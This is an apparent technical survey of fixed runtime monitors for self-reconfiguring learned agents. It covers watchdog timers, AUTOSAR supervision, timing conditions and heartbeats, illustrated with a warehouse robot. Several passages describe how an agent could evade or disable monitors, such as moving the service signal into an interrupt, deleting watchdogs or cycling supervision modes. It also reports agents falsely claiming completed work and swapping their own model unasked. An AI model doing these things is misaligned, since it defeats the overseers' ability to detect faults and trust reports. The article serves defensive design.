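# Independent runtime monitors for learned agents that change their own configuration

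## Agents that change their own settings, and the monitors placed outside them

A learned agent is a system that acts by itself and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training, such as a robot with a trained controller or a language model that writes and runs code. Engineers have usually trained and tested such systems, then left them unchanged in service, but some newer agents alter themselves while they work. An agent's configuration is everything it can change that affects its later behaviour, and a reconfiguration is a change the agent makes to its configuration in service.

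A monitor is a separate component that observes the agent and raises an alarm when the agent breaks a fixed rule. It is non-learned if people set the rule and training never alters it. The best-known kind is the watchdog timer, which resets a machine or puts it into a safe state unless the machine signals it in time. People choose the time limit for one version of the program, so it may no longer fit after an agent reconfigures itself.

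*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats an agent's edit as a reconfiguration only if it persists and alters how the agent solves later tasks. Editing a file to fix a bug is otherwise just part of the agent's job. Persistence also makes mistakes more harmful, because a bad change remains after the task ends.

### What an agent can change

A language-model agent consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the modifiable structures around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic) its scaffold. Agents have already changed parts of their scaffolds, and also their models.

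The weights are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Developers normally freeze them before evaluating the model, and users then get the frozen version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes continual or online learning, in which the model keeps updating while it serves users, so the version in use drifts away from the tested version. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small working example, a model with 0.8 billion weights reads its own weights, proposes an edit, and then uses the edited weights to answer questions and propose the next edit. The loop can improve the model, but many of the edits it keeps make the model worse.

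Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors report a larger case in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). A model with 27 billion weights edited itself without any training and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Both preprints concern direct editing, whereas online learning in the strict sense means training on the data a model encounters while deployed. The difference hardly matters from outside the agent, because either way the agent is running on weights that nobody evaluated beforehand.

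Numerical settings form a second layer. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a language model used feedback from its tasks to choose the data and key hyperparameters (the numbers that govern a training run) for updating its own weights. The experiment allowed one round of self-updating and one type of training. A robot's settings can be much simpler, such as a speed cap or the number of steps its planner looks ahead.

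An agent can also rewrite its stored instructions. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a system in which the agent writes new rules of behaviour into a workspace after it fails, and can retrieve them later. The agent's weights stay fixed, and a program outside the agent determines which rules are kept.

An agent's memory is also part of its configuration. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this on an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Tallam replaced the agent's description of itself with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under that description, and then restored the original text. A second model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 before any edit, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration,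 so about two thirds of the shift remained. The evidence is thin because the test used only five tasks and one judging model, but it fits Tallam's broader observation that some layers are harder to inspect than others. A reviewer can compare two versions of an instruction file line by line, can read a stored memory without learning how much it will affect later decisions, and can judge a change of weights only by the behaviour that follows.

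*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* is the standard example of an agent changing its own program code. It describes an agent that started with basic coding tools, edited its own program, and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. According to the blog post *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the edits included replacing a file editor that overwrote whole files with one that applied only the differences and, by the ninth iteration, adding a tool for finding symbols in large codebases. The agent made these changes between rounds of work. Another system, Live-SWE-agent, rewrites its scaffold in the middle of a task, so there is no pause in which someone could examine the new version.

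The underlying model is the last layer. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test in a secured environment, where the AI security lab Irregular told a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen model to fix an AI application that kept giving wrong answers. The agent replaced the application's model, which was also the model the agent ran on, instead of changing the application's code. Nobody had told it to train or deploy a new model.

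Designers can let an agent change some of its layers and keep others fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) splits an agent into a frozen base model, a small adapter that steers the model and changes online, a versioned harness that may also change, and a loop controller. Changes can also be classified by the role of the part that changes. Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, distinguishes a low-level rule, a control rule, and the norm by which the system evaluates its own revisions. The "hyperagents" in The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* can change their control rule. The component that rewrites the agent is in the same editable program as the component that does the work, so it can rewrite itself as well. Their developers think a fixed, human-written improvement mechanism limits progress.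 A monitor, however, needs a norm that the agent cannot edit, since an editable one is of little use as a check on the agent.

### An invented example: the warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods between shelves at 1.5 metres per second. Every 50 ms, its learned controller reads the sensors, plans, and sends a command to the motors, so the robot travels 7.5 cm between commands.

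The controller may change its own settings in service. In crowded aisles it can deepen its planning, which gives better routes but lengthens the cycle to 180 ms, during which the robot travels 27 cm. It can also load an entirely new configuration, which stops control output for 2 s, or 40 ordinary cycles. If the motors continue with the last command, the robot travels 3 m in that time.

All of this may be intended behaviour, but from outside, the first 2 s of a normal load look exactly like the first 2 s of a crash. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load, so cutting the power whenever in doubt is not a full answer. A designer may therefore prefer a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the learned one.

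### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems use three words for the stages in which a system goes wrong. A fault is the cause, such as a defective line of code or a bad setting. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces once it becomes active. A failure occurs when the system does not deliver the service it should.

Suppose the robot's controller sets its planning depth far too high. This setting is a fault, but it can lie dormant for days if the aisle is empty, because there is little to plan. When the aisle fills up, the planner falls behind, and the controller is using a picture of the aisle that is half a second out of date, which is an error. The failure comes when the controller sends a command too late and the robot clips a shelf. A monitor outside the agent can detect the late command. It can detect the outdated picture only if the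 agent exposes its internal state, and it will hardly ever detect the fault itself unless somebody tests the new setting before the robot uses it.

Reconfiguration also makes restarts less effective. A restart clears errors from working memory, which is enough if a temporary disturbance caused them. But if the agent has saved a fault into its own configuration, the fault returns when the configuration is reloaded.

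The crudest failure that can follow is that the agent stops and produces no output. Stalling is harder to notice because the program keeps running, and may still respond to health checks, but makes no progress. For example, a planner may keep searching for a better route and never settle on one. An agent can also crash repeatedly if each restart loads the same defective configuration. Even a tiny mistake can cause a failure. Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software* describes an experiment in which an agent editing its own code left some instructions outside their quotation marks, causing a syntax error. The agent noticed the problem but used up its permitted tool calls before it could repair it. A separate predictor prompted another revision before the defective program went to evaluation, and the corrected version solved 11 tasks.

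An agent may instead keep running correctly but too slowly. Whether this is a failure depends on where the agent is used. A coding assistant that takes three times as long is a nuisance, but a robot whose cycle grows from 50 to 180 ms may no longer brake in time.

Language-model agents supply most of the evidence on the next kind, wrong results from an agent that appears healthy. Tayebati and colleagues counted 383 self-written rules that their external program rejected after replaying earlier sessions. Of these rejected rules, 211 (55%) repaired the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. A system that checked only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have accepted all 211. A developer's log, *It Rewrote Itself* (2026), describes a cruder case. A model set to modify its own system read file after file and reported that it was done, but had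 written nothing. This happened three times, and each time a check of the actual result caught it. A timer would have raised no alarm, because the agent had neither crashed nor overrun a deadline.

The last possibility is that the monitor itself stops working. An agent that rewrites its own code can delete the line that sends the monitor its signal or alter the records that the monitor reads. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* mentions a self-rewriting agent that removed the markers on which a check relied. A monitor can also fail without the agent's involvement. In *It Rewrote Itself*, a bug in the supervising program's own timeout handler made later checks fail silently. Such failures are hard to notice because a broken monitor raises no alarm, just as a working one raises none when the agent is healthy. The monitor's reliability therefore depends largely on how thoroughly the designer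 has separated it from the agent.

Monitors differ in what they observe. Besides watchdog timers, there are heartbeat monitors, which check for messages that the agent sends at regular intervals and treat a missing message as a sign of failure. Progress monitors check that a counter rises as the agent finishes pieces of work. Output limits reject commands outside a permitted range. Property checks compare the sequence of events with a formally stated rule, and outcome checks examine the finished work.

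| Failure | In the warehouse robot | Monitor that could see it | Monitor that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A new configuration never finishes loading | Watchdog timer, heartbeat | Output limits that examine only the commands that arrive |
| Stalling | The planner runs on without settling on a route | Progress counter | Heartbeat from a part of the program that still runs |
| Crashing repeatedly | Every restart loads the same bad settings | Count of restarts within a set period | Watchdog timer alone, which resets the robot each time without registering the pattern |
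| Running too slowly | The cycle takes 180 ms where the robot needs 50 ms | Watchdog timer with a limit under 180 ms | Heartbeat with a limit of a second or more |
| Wrong results while appearing healthy | Punctual commands lead to the wrong shelf | Outcome check; property check or output limits if the mistake breaks their rule; test of the change before use | Watchdog timer, heartbeat |
| Losing the monitor | New code no longer sends the signal, or switches off the alarm | Second monitor beyond the agent's reach; a safe state that sets in when signals cease | The monitor that has gone |

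### What a fixed rule offers, and what it gives up

The first argument for non-learned monitors is that they are small. A timer for the warehouse robot needs a clock, a stored limit and a comparison. One engineer can read all of it and work out the longest possible delay between a hang and the alarm, which nobody can do for a learned controller with millions of weights.

A fixed monitor also stays the same when the agent changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that evidence gathered for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. By that standard, an agent that reconfigures itself every day would need new evidence every day, which few operators could supply. The analysis of the timer remains valid because the timer will still raise an alarm after the stated silence, whatever happens to the controller's weights.

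The timer still works the same way after the agent changes its settings, but its limit may no longer suit the agent. Suppose an engineer chose a limit of 100 ms because the controller took 50 ms. If the controller then deepens its planning and takes 180 ms, the timer raises an alarm even though the agent is working properly. Raising the limit to 2.5 s to allow for loading stops these false alarms, but after a real hang the robot can travel 3.75 m before anything reacts. In both cases, the agent has left the monitor alone but changed its own timing, which the limit has to match.

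A learned monitor could in principle adapt to the agent's new pace. But it could also learn to treat a slow decline as normal, and it would need its own evaluation, which brings back the problem the monitor was meant to solve. Some designs fall between fixed and learned monitors. An engineer may measure a threshold once and then freeze it, or may apply a fixed rule to uncertain inputs. For example, the program of Tayebati and colleagues rejects a new rule if any measured score falls by 0.05 or more, but the scores come from an evaluation service that can be noisy.

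A fixed rule covers only what it mentions. If the robot sends a command every 50 ms, a timer detects no fault, even when each command takes the goods further from where they belong. Outcome checks cover more but still have limits. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect damage to behaviour that none of their stored test cases exercise, and they assume that the agent cannot edit the checking program and does not try to get round it. People can always add rules to close some of the gaps, but every rule rests on its own assumptions about the agent, and someone has to review them whenever the agent changes.

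## Watchdog timers and how their time limits are set

Engineers build watchdog timers into machines that nobody could restart by hand in time, such as space probes and car controllers. Most of the problems that reconfiguration causes for these timers come from their time limits.

### From countdown to reset

The timer holds a counter that drops by one with each tick of the timer's clock. When the agent finishes a cycle of work, it sends a service signal, usually by writing to a particular hardware address, which sets the counter back to its starting value. If the agent crashes, hangs or falls far enough behind, no signal arrives in time and the counter reaches zero. The timer then expires and triggers the reaction its designers chose, such as resetting the processor or forcing the outputs into a safe state, for instance by switching off the motors.

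CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide to a version of Linux for cars, describes how a program uses a watchdog timer. The program opens the timer as it would open a file, which starts the countdown with a default limit. The program then sets its own limit, begins its periodic work and writes to the timer after each round. The timer expires if the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashes and stops everything running on it. It also expires if the kernel terminates the program after a fatal error, or if the program slows down until a write comes too late. The timer is in separate hardware, so it keeps counting in each case.

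Letting the watched program set the time limit does no harm when a person wrote the program and nobody will change it in service. But a learned agent that can rewrite its own code can raise the limit from 250 ms to an hour, and the timer will use the new limit. It is safer to set the limit in a small fixed program that the agent cannot edit. This program opens the timer, sets the limit once and passes on the agent's signals.

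Designers need to choose the watchdog's response as carefully as its time limit. An immediate reset suits a moving robot poorly because the computer may take several seconds to boot, during which it cannot control the motors. Designers can therefore use a multi-stage watchdog. In CentOS's example, the first expiry raises an interrupt, which makes the processor stop its current work and run a short routine, and the second expiry resets the system. In the warehouse robot, the first stage could apply the brakes and the second could restart the computer. But if the braking routine runs on the same processor as the learned controller and that processor stops working, the first stage cannot apply the brakes, and the robot has to wait for the second stage.

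Agents that run on servers often have only a software substitute for the hardware timer. On most Linux machines this is systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. It can restart a service that fails to respond on time, such as a coding agent whose process has hung. According to CentOS, systemd cannot serve as an external watchdog, because it depends on ordinary Linux timers and a kernel crash stops it too.

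### Early signals and wrong answers

A plain timer accepts any signal that comes before the limit, however early. Suppose a defective edit makes the robot's controller skip its planning and jump straight to the end of the cycle. Each cycle then takes 2 ms, the signals come 25 times as often as they should, and the timer never expires. A window watchdog catches this fault because it accepts a signal only between a lower and an upper limit. With a lower limit of 40 ms, it would react to the first shortened cycle.

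The window depends on a second assumption, that a healthy cycle never takes less than a certain time. An agent can break this assumption by improving. If the controller learns to plan equally good routes in 30 ms, the watchdog resets the robot even though nothing is wrong. Widening the window avoids the false alarm but weakens the check. If a robot alternates between cycles of 50 and 180 ms, the window must cover both, so a 180 ms deep plan that breaks off after 90 ms passes as healthy.

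At each reload, a question-and-answer watchdog presents a query, such as a small calculation or an operation on a pattern of bits, and the software must return the right result on time. A program stuck in a loop that happens to keep writing to the service address would still reload a plain timer, but it is unlikely to return correct answers.

A correct answer gives good evidence that the processor and the routine that calculates it are working, but much less evidence about the planner. The routine may be only ten lines long, and an agent could rewrite everything else without changing them. A designer can spread the calculation over the whole control cycle, so that reading the sensors, planning and sending the command each contribute a part and skipping a step makes the answer wrong. This helps as long as the parts of the calculation stay where the designer put them. An agent that reorganizes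 its own code might well move them into a single function, which would still produce correct answers.

### Where the signal comes from

The place in the program that sends the service signal matters as much as the type of timer. Many processors have a clock that interrupts the main program at regular intervals, say every 10 ms. If the interrupt routine sends the signal, it can keep arriving on time after the main program has hung, so the watchdog would not detect the failure.

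An interrupt routine that services the watchdog timer will keep doing so on time even when the main program has hung. If the planner is stuck in an endless loop, the interrupt fires after 10 ms, the routine services the timer, and the processor returns to the loop. This shows only that the interrupt still runs. A background process on a server that only signals at intervals has the same defect.

An agent could arrive at this design without intending to evade the monitor. If it searches for edits that reduce the number of resets, it might find that moving one line into the interrupt routine removes every reset that a hung planner would cause. The robot would drive as before in an ordinary test, so the edit would look like a success.

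The usual remedy is to require a report from each part of the program before restarting the hardware timer. In *Watchdog Manager*, a software service for Silicon Labs microcontrollers, a developer can create up to 32 software watchdogs, one for each periodic task. The service restarts the hardware timer only when all the enabled watchdogs have reported, so a hung planner causes a reset even if the sensors and motors are still reporting. However, the program can also disable or delete individual watchdogs while it runs. A learned agent with access to those functions could remove the planner's watchdog, and a hung planner would then no longer cause a reset.

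Anything that can put the processor to sleep can also suspend some watchdogs. The Silicon Labs service, for example, stops counting in all sleep modes, which prevents needless resets while a device is idle. Texas Instruments' *WDG Module* instead describes a watchdog that runs on its own internal oscillator and keeps working in standby, when the main processor's clock is off.

A separate clock also matters for certification. According to Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, lists several techniques against hardware failures that disturb the sequence of a program. One is a watchdog that runs on its own clock and may also reject signals that come too early. Another checks both the timing and the order of the program's steps. Each technique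 has a maximum diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures it detects) that a designer may claim. This coverage does not measure the chance of catching a bad reconfiguration by a learned agent, because the hardware is still working correctly when the agent saves a bad setting.

### Three checks in a car's watchdog manager

Modern cars use a more elaborate scheme. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes a common software architecture for vehicles. Its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) describes a software module that stands between the programs and the hardware watchdog. Developers mark important places in a program as checkpoints, and the program reports to the manager each time it passes one. The manager checks these reports against fixed rules and lets service signals reach the hardware timer as long as the rules hold.

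**Alive supervision** counts how often a checkpoint reports within a set period. Its parameters are the expected number of reports, a lower margin, an upper margin, and the length of the period. The warehouse robot completes a cycle every 50 ms, so an engineer might expect 20 reports per second with a margin of 2 either way. If the agent then deepens its planning and takes 180 ms per cycle, only 5 or 6 reports arrive each second, and the check fails even though the agent is working correctly.

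Counting over a whole second also delays detection. In the worst case, the controller hangs just after its eighteenth report, so that period still passes and the alarm comes at the end of the next one, about 1.15 s after the hang. The robot can travel 1.7 m in that time. The count can also miss a 250 ms pause that straddles two periods, because each period loses only two reports and still passes. Shortening the period to 200 ms, with 4 expected reports and a margin of 1, cuts the worst-case delay to about 300 ms, but a single late report then uses up the whole margin.

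**Deadline supervision** measures the time between two checkpoints and compares it with a minimum and a maximum. For the robot, the engineer could require that 30 to 100 ms pass between reading the sensors and sending the motor command. In its basic form, this check runs only when the program reaches the second checkpoint, so it misses a planner that never finishes. In 2019, AUTOSAR added optional timeout detection, in which the manager also checks regularly for measurements that have started but not ended.

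Even with that option, if the program passes the first checkpoint again before it reaches the second, the manager overwrites the old starting time, and AUTOSAR does not count this as an error. A planner that gives up and restarts every 80 ms would therefore never exceed a maximum of 100 ms, although it never produces a route. The check of the program's order can detect these restarts.

**Logical supervision** checks that a program moves between checkpoints in a permitted order. The developer draws a graph of the allowed steps, and the manager verifies that the program follows it. For example, if "plan" may lead only to "send command", then "read sensors" straight after "plan" is a violation. Adding checkpoints makes the check more sensitive but the configuration larger and more complicated. Libraries, which are shared collections of ready-made functions, cannot report to the manager. A learned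 controller that runs its neural network through a library may therefore spend most of its cycle in code the manager cannot monitor.

The graph describes the program as its developers wrote it. An agent that changes only its planning depth keeps its steps in the same order, so the graph remains valid. An agent that rewrites its code may add a step, merge two steps or drop a checkpoint, and the manager then raises an alarm even though the change may not be a fault. Worse, the agent might keep every checkpoint report in the right order but remove the code between them, and logical supervision would not detect the change.

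#### From a failed check to a reset

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), an earlier edition, defines what happens after a failed check. A deadline or logical failure immediately changes the program's status to "expired". Engineers can make the alive check more tolerant by allowing some failed periods. If they allow two, the first two change the status to "failed", and a third in a row changes it to "expired". With the robot's one-second periods, this raises the worst delay from 1.15 s to 3.15 s, during which the robot travels 4.7 m.

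Each successful period lowers the count of failures by one. A controller that fails every other second would therefore never expire, since each success cancels the previous failure. This is sensible for a brief overload, but less so for an agent that has settled into a configuration that works only half the time.

After expiry, engineers can postpone the reset for a set number of cycles so that the software can record the error. The manager then lets the hardware timer run out. The timer also runs out if the manager itself stops, because the manager has to keep renewing a counter in the driver, the software that services the hardware timer, and the driver stops sending service signals when the counter reaches zero. This protects against a manager that has stopped, but one with a programming error may keep renewing the counter. AUTOSAR suggests placing checkpoints inside the manager as well,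 and recommends that safety-related systems use a direct processor reset alongside the watchdog reset, so that there are two ways to shut down.

The manager also has to run on time. Its alive check and timeout detection run in a function that the operating system calls at regular intervals. Irregular calls can delay alarms, cause false ones or make the alive check miss a failure. If something blocks the calls, only the hardware timer remains. A learned controller that uses more of a shared processor's time after a reconfiguration can therefore disturb the monitor without changing its code.

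#### Supervision modes

A vehicle behaves differently when it is starting, driving or in sleep mode, so engineers can define several supervision modes. Each mode specifies which programs the manager checks, which alive and deadline parameters it uses, and how it handles each hardware watchdog. The robot could have a normal mode set for 20 reports per second and a deep-planning mode set for 5 or 6. When the agent deepens its planning, the manager switches modes and avoids the false alarm.

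This works for changes that engineers foresaw, because they fix the modes in advance. A cycle time that the agent discovers in service has no matching mode. No mode can help if the agent changes the structure of its code, because the graph of permitted steps within a program is the same in every mode, and a mode can only switch the check of that program on or off.

An agent that can request mode switches can also use them to escape the check. When the manager enters a mode in which it does not supervise a program, it sets that program's results to correct and its count of failed periods to zero. An agent that switched to such a mode and back after each failed period would never expire. Mode switches have no effect once the system has expired, but an agent that switches early enough prevents expiry. The designer therefore has to keep the agent from calling the functions that switch modes and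 shut the manager down. AUTOSAR warns that shutting down the manager after an expiry can hinder the reaction to the error.

### The two conditions on the time limit

Whichever watchdog a designer chooses, somebody has to decide how long it should wait. CentOS gives a rule for how late the alarm may come: the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time in which the fault could lead to a hazardous event. Adding the agent's own pace and the error of the clock gives two conditions on the limit T. They use four other quantities:

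- C is the longest gap between two service signals while the agent is healthy.
- R is the reaction time, from the timer's expiry until the robot is in a safe state.
- D is the longest time the robot can go from the start of a fault to a safe state without causing harm.
- r is the clock error, as a fraction. A clock with r = 1% may run up to 1% fast or slow.

A fast clock counts 1 + r seconds while one real second passes, so the timer expires early, after T/(1 + r). A healthy agent must have signalled by then, even in its slowest cycle:

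C < T/(1 + r)

A slow clock counts only 1 − r seconds per real second, so the timer expires late, after T/(1 − r). The worst moment for a hang is immediately after a service signal, because the whole count still has to run down. The reaction follows, and both together must fit into D:

T/(1 − r) + R ≤ D

Rearranged, the conditions give a range for T:

C(1 + r) < T ≤ (D − R)(1 − r)

The lower end of the range for the time limit depends on the agent, and the upper end depends on the brakes, the speed and the surroundings. A reconfiguration can change the lower end immediately, but changes to the agent's software don't increase the distance to an obstacle such as a shelf.

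Suppose the warehouse robot has R = 300 ms, D = 600 ms and r = 1%. The upper bound on T is then 300 × 0.99 = 297 ms. With deep planning, C is 180 ms, so T must exceed 181.8 ms. A limit of 250 ms satisfies both bounds. The timer then expires after 247.5 ms at the earliest, well above C, and after 252.5 ms at the latest, so the robot reaches a safe state within 552.5 ms.

Suppose the agent then proposes a still deeper search with C = 350 ms. T would have to be above 353.5 ms but no more than 297 ms, which is impossible, so the designer's rule must reject the configuration, however good its routes are. With these values, the robot can accept only configurations whose longest gap is below about 294 ms.

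| Longest healthy gap C | Clock error r | T must exceed | T may be at most | Does T = 250 ms work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1% | 50.5 ms | 297 ms | Yes |
| 180 ms | 1% | 181.8 ms | 297 ms | Yes |
| 180 ms | 10% | 198 ms | 270 ms | Yes |
| 180 ms | 25% | 225 ms | 225 ms | No, and no other value does |
| 350 ms | 1% | 353.5 ms | 297 ms | No, and no other value does |

Clock error narrows the range from both ends. At 1% it hardly matters, but a crude oscillator that drifts by 25% rules out a configuration that a better clock would permit. If the timer takes its ticks from the processor's clock, the agent may be able to change the error itself. Halving the processor's speed to save power would turn a limit of 250 ms into one of 500 ms, and the robot would reach a safe state only after 800 ms. (Shared clocks and power supplies come up again under "What independence from the agent requires".)

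Real designs have further delays that must be counted in the second condition. A software monitor that checks for overdue signals every 50 ms may react up to 50 ms late. In the example, this raises the total from 552.5 ms to 602.5 ms, which is just too long, so the designer would have to lower T or check more often. The tolerated failures and postponed resets of the car's watchdog manager also add to the total. In a two-stage timer, both stages must fit within the time allowed if the first reaction might fail. A first stage of 190 ms and a second of 100 ms would meet the condition, with a safe state after at most 593 ms. If the signal crosses a network, variation in the network's delay lengthens the gaps that the timer observes, a problem that is covered in "Heartbeats and progress counters".

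The lower limit W of a window watchdog must meet a third condition. A slow clock opens the window late, after W/(1 − r), so the shortest healthy gap must be longer than that. For 50 ms cycles and a clock error of 1%, W must be below 49.5 ms.

Slowing the robot can sometimes make refusal unnecessary. If D = 600 ms is the time the robot takes to cover 90 cm at full speed, slowing to 1 m/s raises D to 900 ms. The upper end of the range then rises to 594 ms, and the search with C = 350 ms becomes acceptable. A component that the agent cannot reconfigure must enforce the speed cap. Otherwise, the agent could remove the cap and keep the longer time limit.

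Fixing T near its upper end, say at 290 ms, is simpler than letting the agent submit a new T with every reconfiguration, which adds one more setting for a faulty change to corrupt. Every new configuration then has to keep the agent within this limit, and detection is slower for an agent that usually takes only 50 ms.

By contrast, a stalled coding agent may do no harm for an hour, so its time limit can be long. The minimum is harder to set, because one step may take two seconds and the next, which compiles a large program, may take twenty minutes. A limit long enough for the compilation will detect a session that has stopped for good, but only long after it stopped.

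### Why an old measurement no longer bounds the cycle

Both the choice of T and the decision to refuse a configuration depend on C. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run. Engineers estimate it by running the program many times and adding a margin to the longest time measured, or by analysing every possible path through the program on a model of the processor. Either way, the result applies to one program with one set of settings on one machine.

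A reconfiguration can change an agent's running time, and some kinds of change are riskier than others. New weights in a network of fixed size usually don't affect running time, because the processor performs the same number of multiplications whatever their values. The exception is when the network's output determines how much work follows, as when a planner searches until a learned score is high enough, or a language model writes until it produces an end marker. New weights can then double the running time even though the code is unchanged. Numerical settings such as planning depth affect running time directly, and longer stored instructions give a language model more text to process at each step. New code or a different model can change everything that determines running time, making the old timing estimate no more reliable than a guess.

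Suppose engineers measured the robot's controller at 50 ms and set C to 60 ms to be safe. After the agent deepens its planning, the file still lists C as 60 ms, so a check against the permitted 294 ms will pass however long the controller now takes. This error is harder to notice than a false alarm because the engineers approved every number in the check.

Repeating the measurement for each new configuration helps, but a few hundred test cycles in an empty aisle may not show how long a cycle takes in a crowded aisle, where it takes longest. The agent should not supply the figure, because a fault in the agent could affect both the configuration and the measurement of it.

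A stronger approach is to enforce C instead of predicting it. Many planners can keep a usable route ready and improve it until they are stopped. A fixed scheduler outside the agent's configuration could stop the planner after 150 ms and use the best route found so far. If sending the command and the signal takes at most another 30 ms, C is 180 ms however deep the agent has set its search. Engineers then have to verify the scheduler once instead of measuring the planner after every change. If the agent sets its search too deep, the planner returns poorer routes instead of missing its deadline, and another monitor has to detect them.

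This does not work for every step. A motor command cannot be half sent, and a network that has completed half its layers usually has produced no usable output. For these steps, the scheduler can discard the late result and switch to the backup controller.

### Getting through a two-second reload

If the designer treats the robot's 2 s reload as an ordinary gap, C is 2,000 ms, far more than the 294 ms the robot can tolerate at full speed. The timer will reset the robot in the middle of every reload unless the designer allows for reloads.

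One option is to reload only when the robot is standing still. A stationary robot on a level floor can go without control for a long time, so D rises above 600 ms and the time limit can be longer. This causes little delay for a warehouse robot that reloads a few times a day, although it may block an aisle and hold up other robots. A separate component should confirm from the wheel sensors that the robot is stationary, since a faulty controller may report the wrong speed. The method doesn't work for machines that need control even at rest, such as a balancing robot or a drone in the air.

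Another option is to keep the old controller running while the new one loads in the background. The old controller keeps sending commands and service signals every 50 ms, and the robot switches to the new one between two cycles, so the timer needs no exception. The robot does need enough memory for two controllers, and the loading competes with the old controller for the processor, so engineers have to determine C while a load is in progress. The service signals also don't indicate whether the load is working. If it hangs, the robot continues safely with its old configuration, but the hang may go unnoticed for weeks. A separate deadline of 2.5 s for the load would detect it.

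The third option is a grace period, during which the timer allows a longer interval between signals. Cars already need something like it at startup, because the hardware watchdog may be running before the watchdog manager is ready. AUTOSAR recommends an initial timeout long enough to last until the manager is ready, and a similar final timeout for shutdown. The timer keeps counting throughout, so it still resets a system that hangs while booting.

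A grace period does not by itself make a reload safe, because extending the timer's limit does not stop a moving robot. The second condition applies to the grace period as well as to T, so a grace period of 2.5 s is acceptable only while something else keeps the robot from doing harm, such as a confirmed standstill or a backup controller that has taken over the driving.

The number of grace periods matters as much as their length. If the agent can obtain n grace periods of length G in a row, a fault that begins during the first may go undetected for n × G plus the ordinary limit. Without a cap on n, the detection time has no upper bound. This can happen even when the agent is not trying to avoid detection. Unlike a controller that has stopped completely, a loader with a damaged file can keep requesting more time. It fails after 1.9 s and tries again, requesting another 2.5 s before each attempt.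 The rule allows every request, so the robot blocks the aisle until a person comes to look.

The designer can prevent this by granting one grace period per load and no second one until the new configuration has run normally for a while, say for 200 cycles of 50 ms. A component outside the agent must count the cycles and grant the time. If the load has not finished after 2.5 s, the timer expires as usual. The reset should then restore the previous configuration, because retrying the same file could start a restart loop (see "Testing a change before it is kept, and undoing it afterwards"). Requiring at least ten minutes between grace periods would also limit the time without an ordinary timeout to 2.5 s in every 600 s, or about 0.4% of the robot's service time.

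## Heartbeats and progress counters

A watchdog timer sits next to the processor it protects and gets its signal over a short wire, but many agents run far from their monitors. A coding agent may run in a data centre on another continent, and the computer that dispatches a fleet of warehouse robots exchanges messages with them only by radio. A remote monitor relies on heartbeats, which are messages the agent sends at regular intervals. The network can delay or lose these messages, so a missing heartbeat may mean either that the agent has failed or that the message was delayed or lost.

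### Dead or merely slow

Suppose the dispatching computer has received nothing from a robot for 10 s. The robot may have crashed, it may be in the middle of a very slow cycle, or its last message may still be on the way. If nothing limits how slow the agent and the network can be, no waiting time is long enough to rule out the last two. A healthy agent could always take a second longer than the designer allowed, and until its message arrives, the monitor can't tell it from a dead one. A monitor that eventually detects every dead agent will therefore sometimes raise an alarm on a live one.

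*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers processes with no synchronized clocks and no limits on speed or message delay, so none of them can tell whether another has stopped or is running very slowly. It proves that no protocol can guarantee that these processes agree on a yes-or-no value if even one of them may stop without warning. This holds even if the network eventually delivers every message. The proof starts from a state in which both answers are still possible and shows that delaying the right message always leads to another such state, so the decision can be put off forever. The result applies directly to a group of monitors that must agree on whether to replace an agent.

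Real systems usually have some time limits, even if nobody knows them exactly. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines two cases in which the limits are only partly known. Either a maximum message delay exists but nobody knows its value, or the maximum is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards. Both cases can also cover the relative speed of the processors. In either case, the processes can reach agreement if a majority of them keeps working, so a group of three monitors can lose one and a group of five can lose two.

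When an agent reconfigures itself, it mainly affects the limit on speed. Engineers can estimate a network's delays fairly well by measuring it for a month, but the agent's speed may change with its next reconfiguration. Each reconfiguration can begin a new unsettled period, and an agent that changes itself every few minutes might never stay settled long enough.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg accepted that failure detectors make mistakes and worked out which mistakes are tolerable. They describe a detector by its completeness and accuracy. Completeness requires it to eventually report every process that crashes, and accuracy limits how it may wrongly report running processes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by always reporting every process or accurate by never reporting any.

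"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" shows that processes can reach agreement if a majority of them keep working, even when their failure detector makes infinitely many mistakes, as long as it eventually stops suspecting at least one healthy process. If the detector does worse than that, the processes may never decide, but they will not reach different decisions. A designer of monitors can aim for the same property, so that a false alarm only causes a delay.

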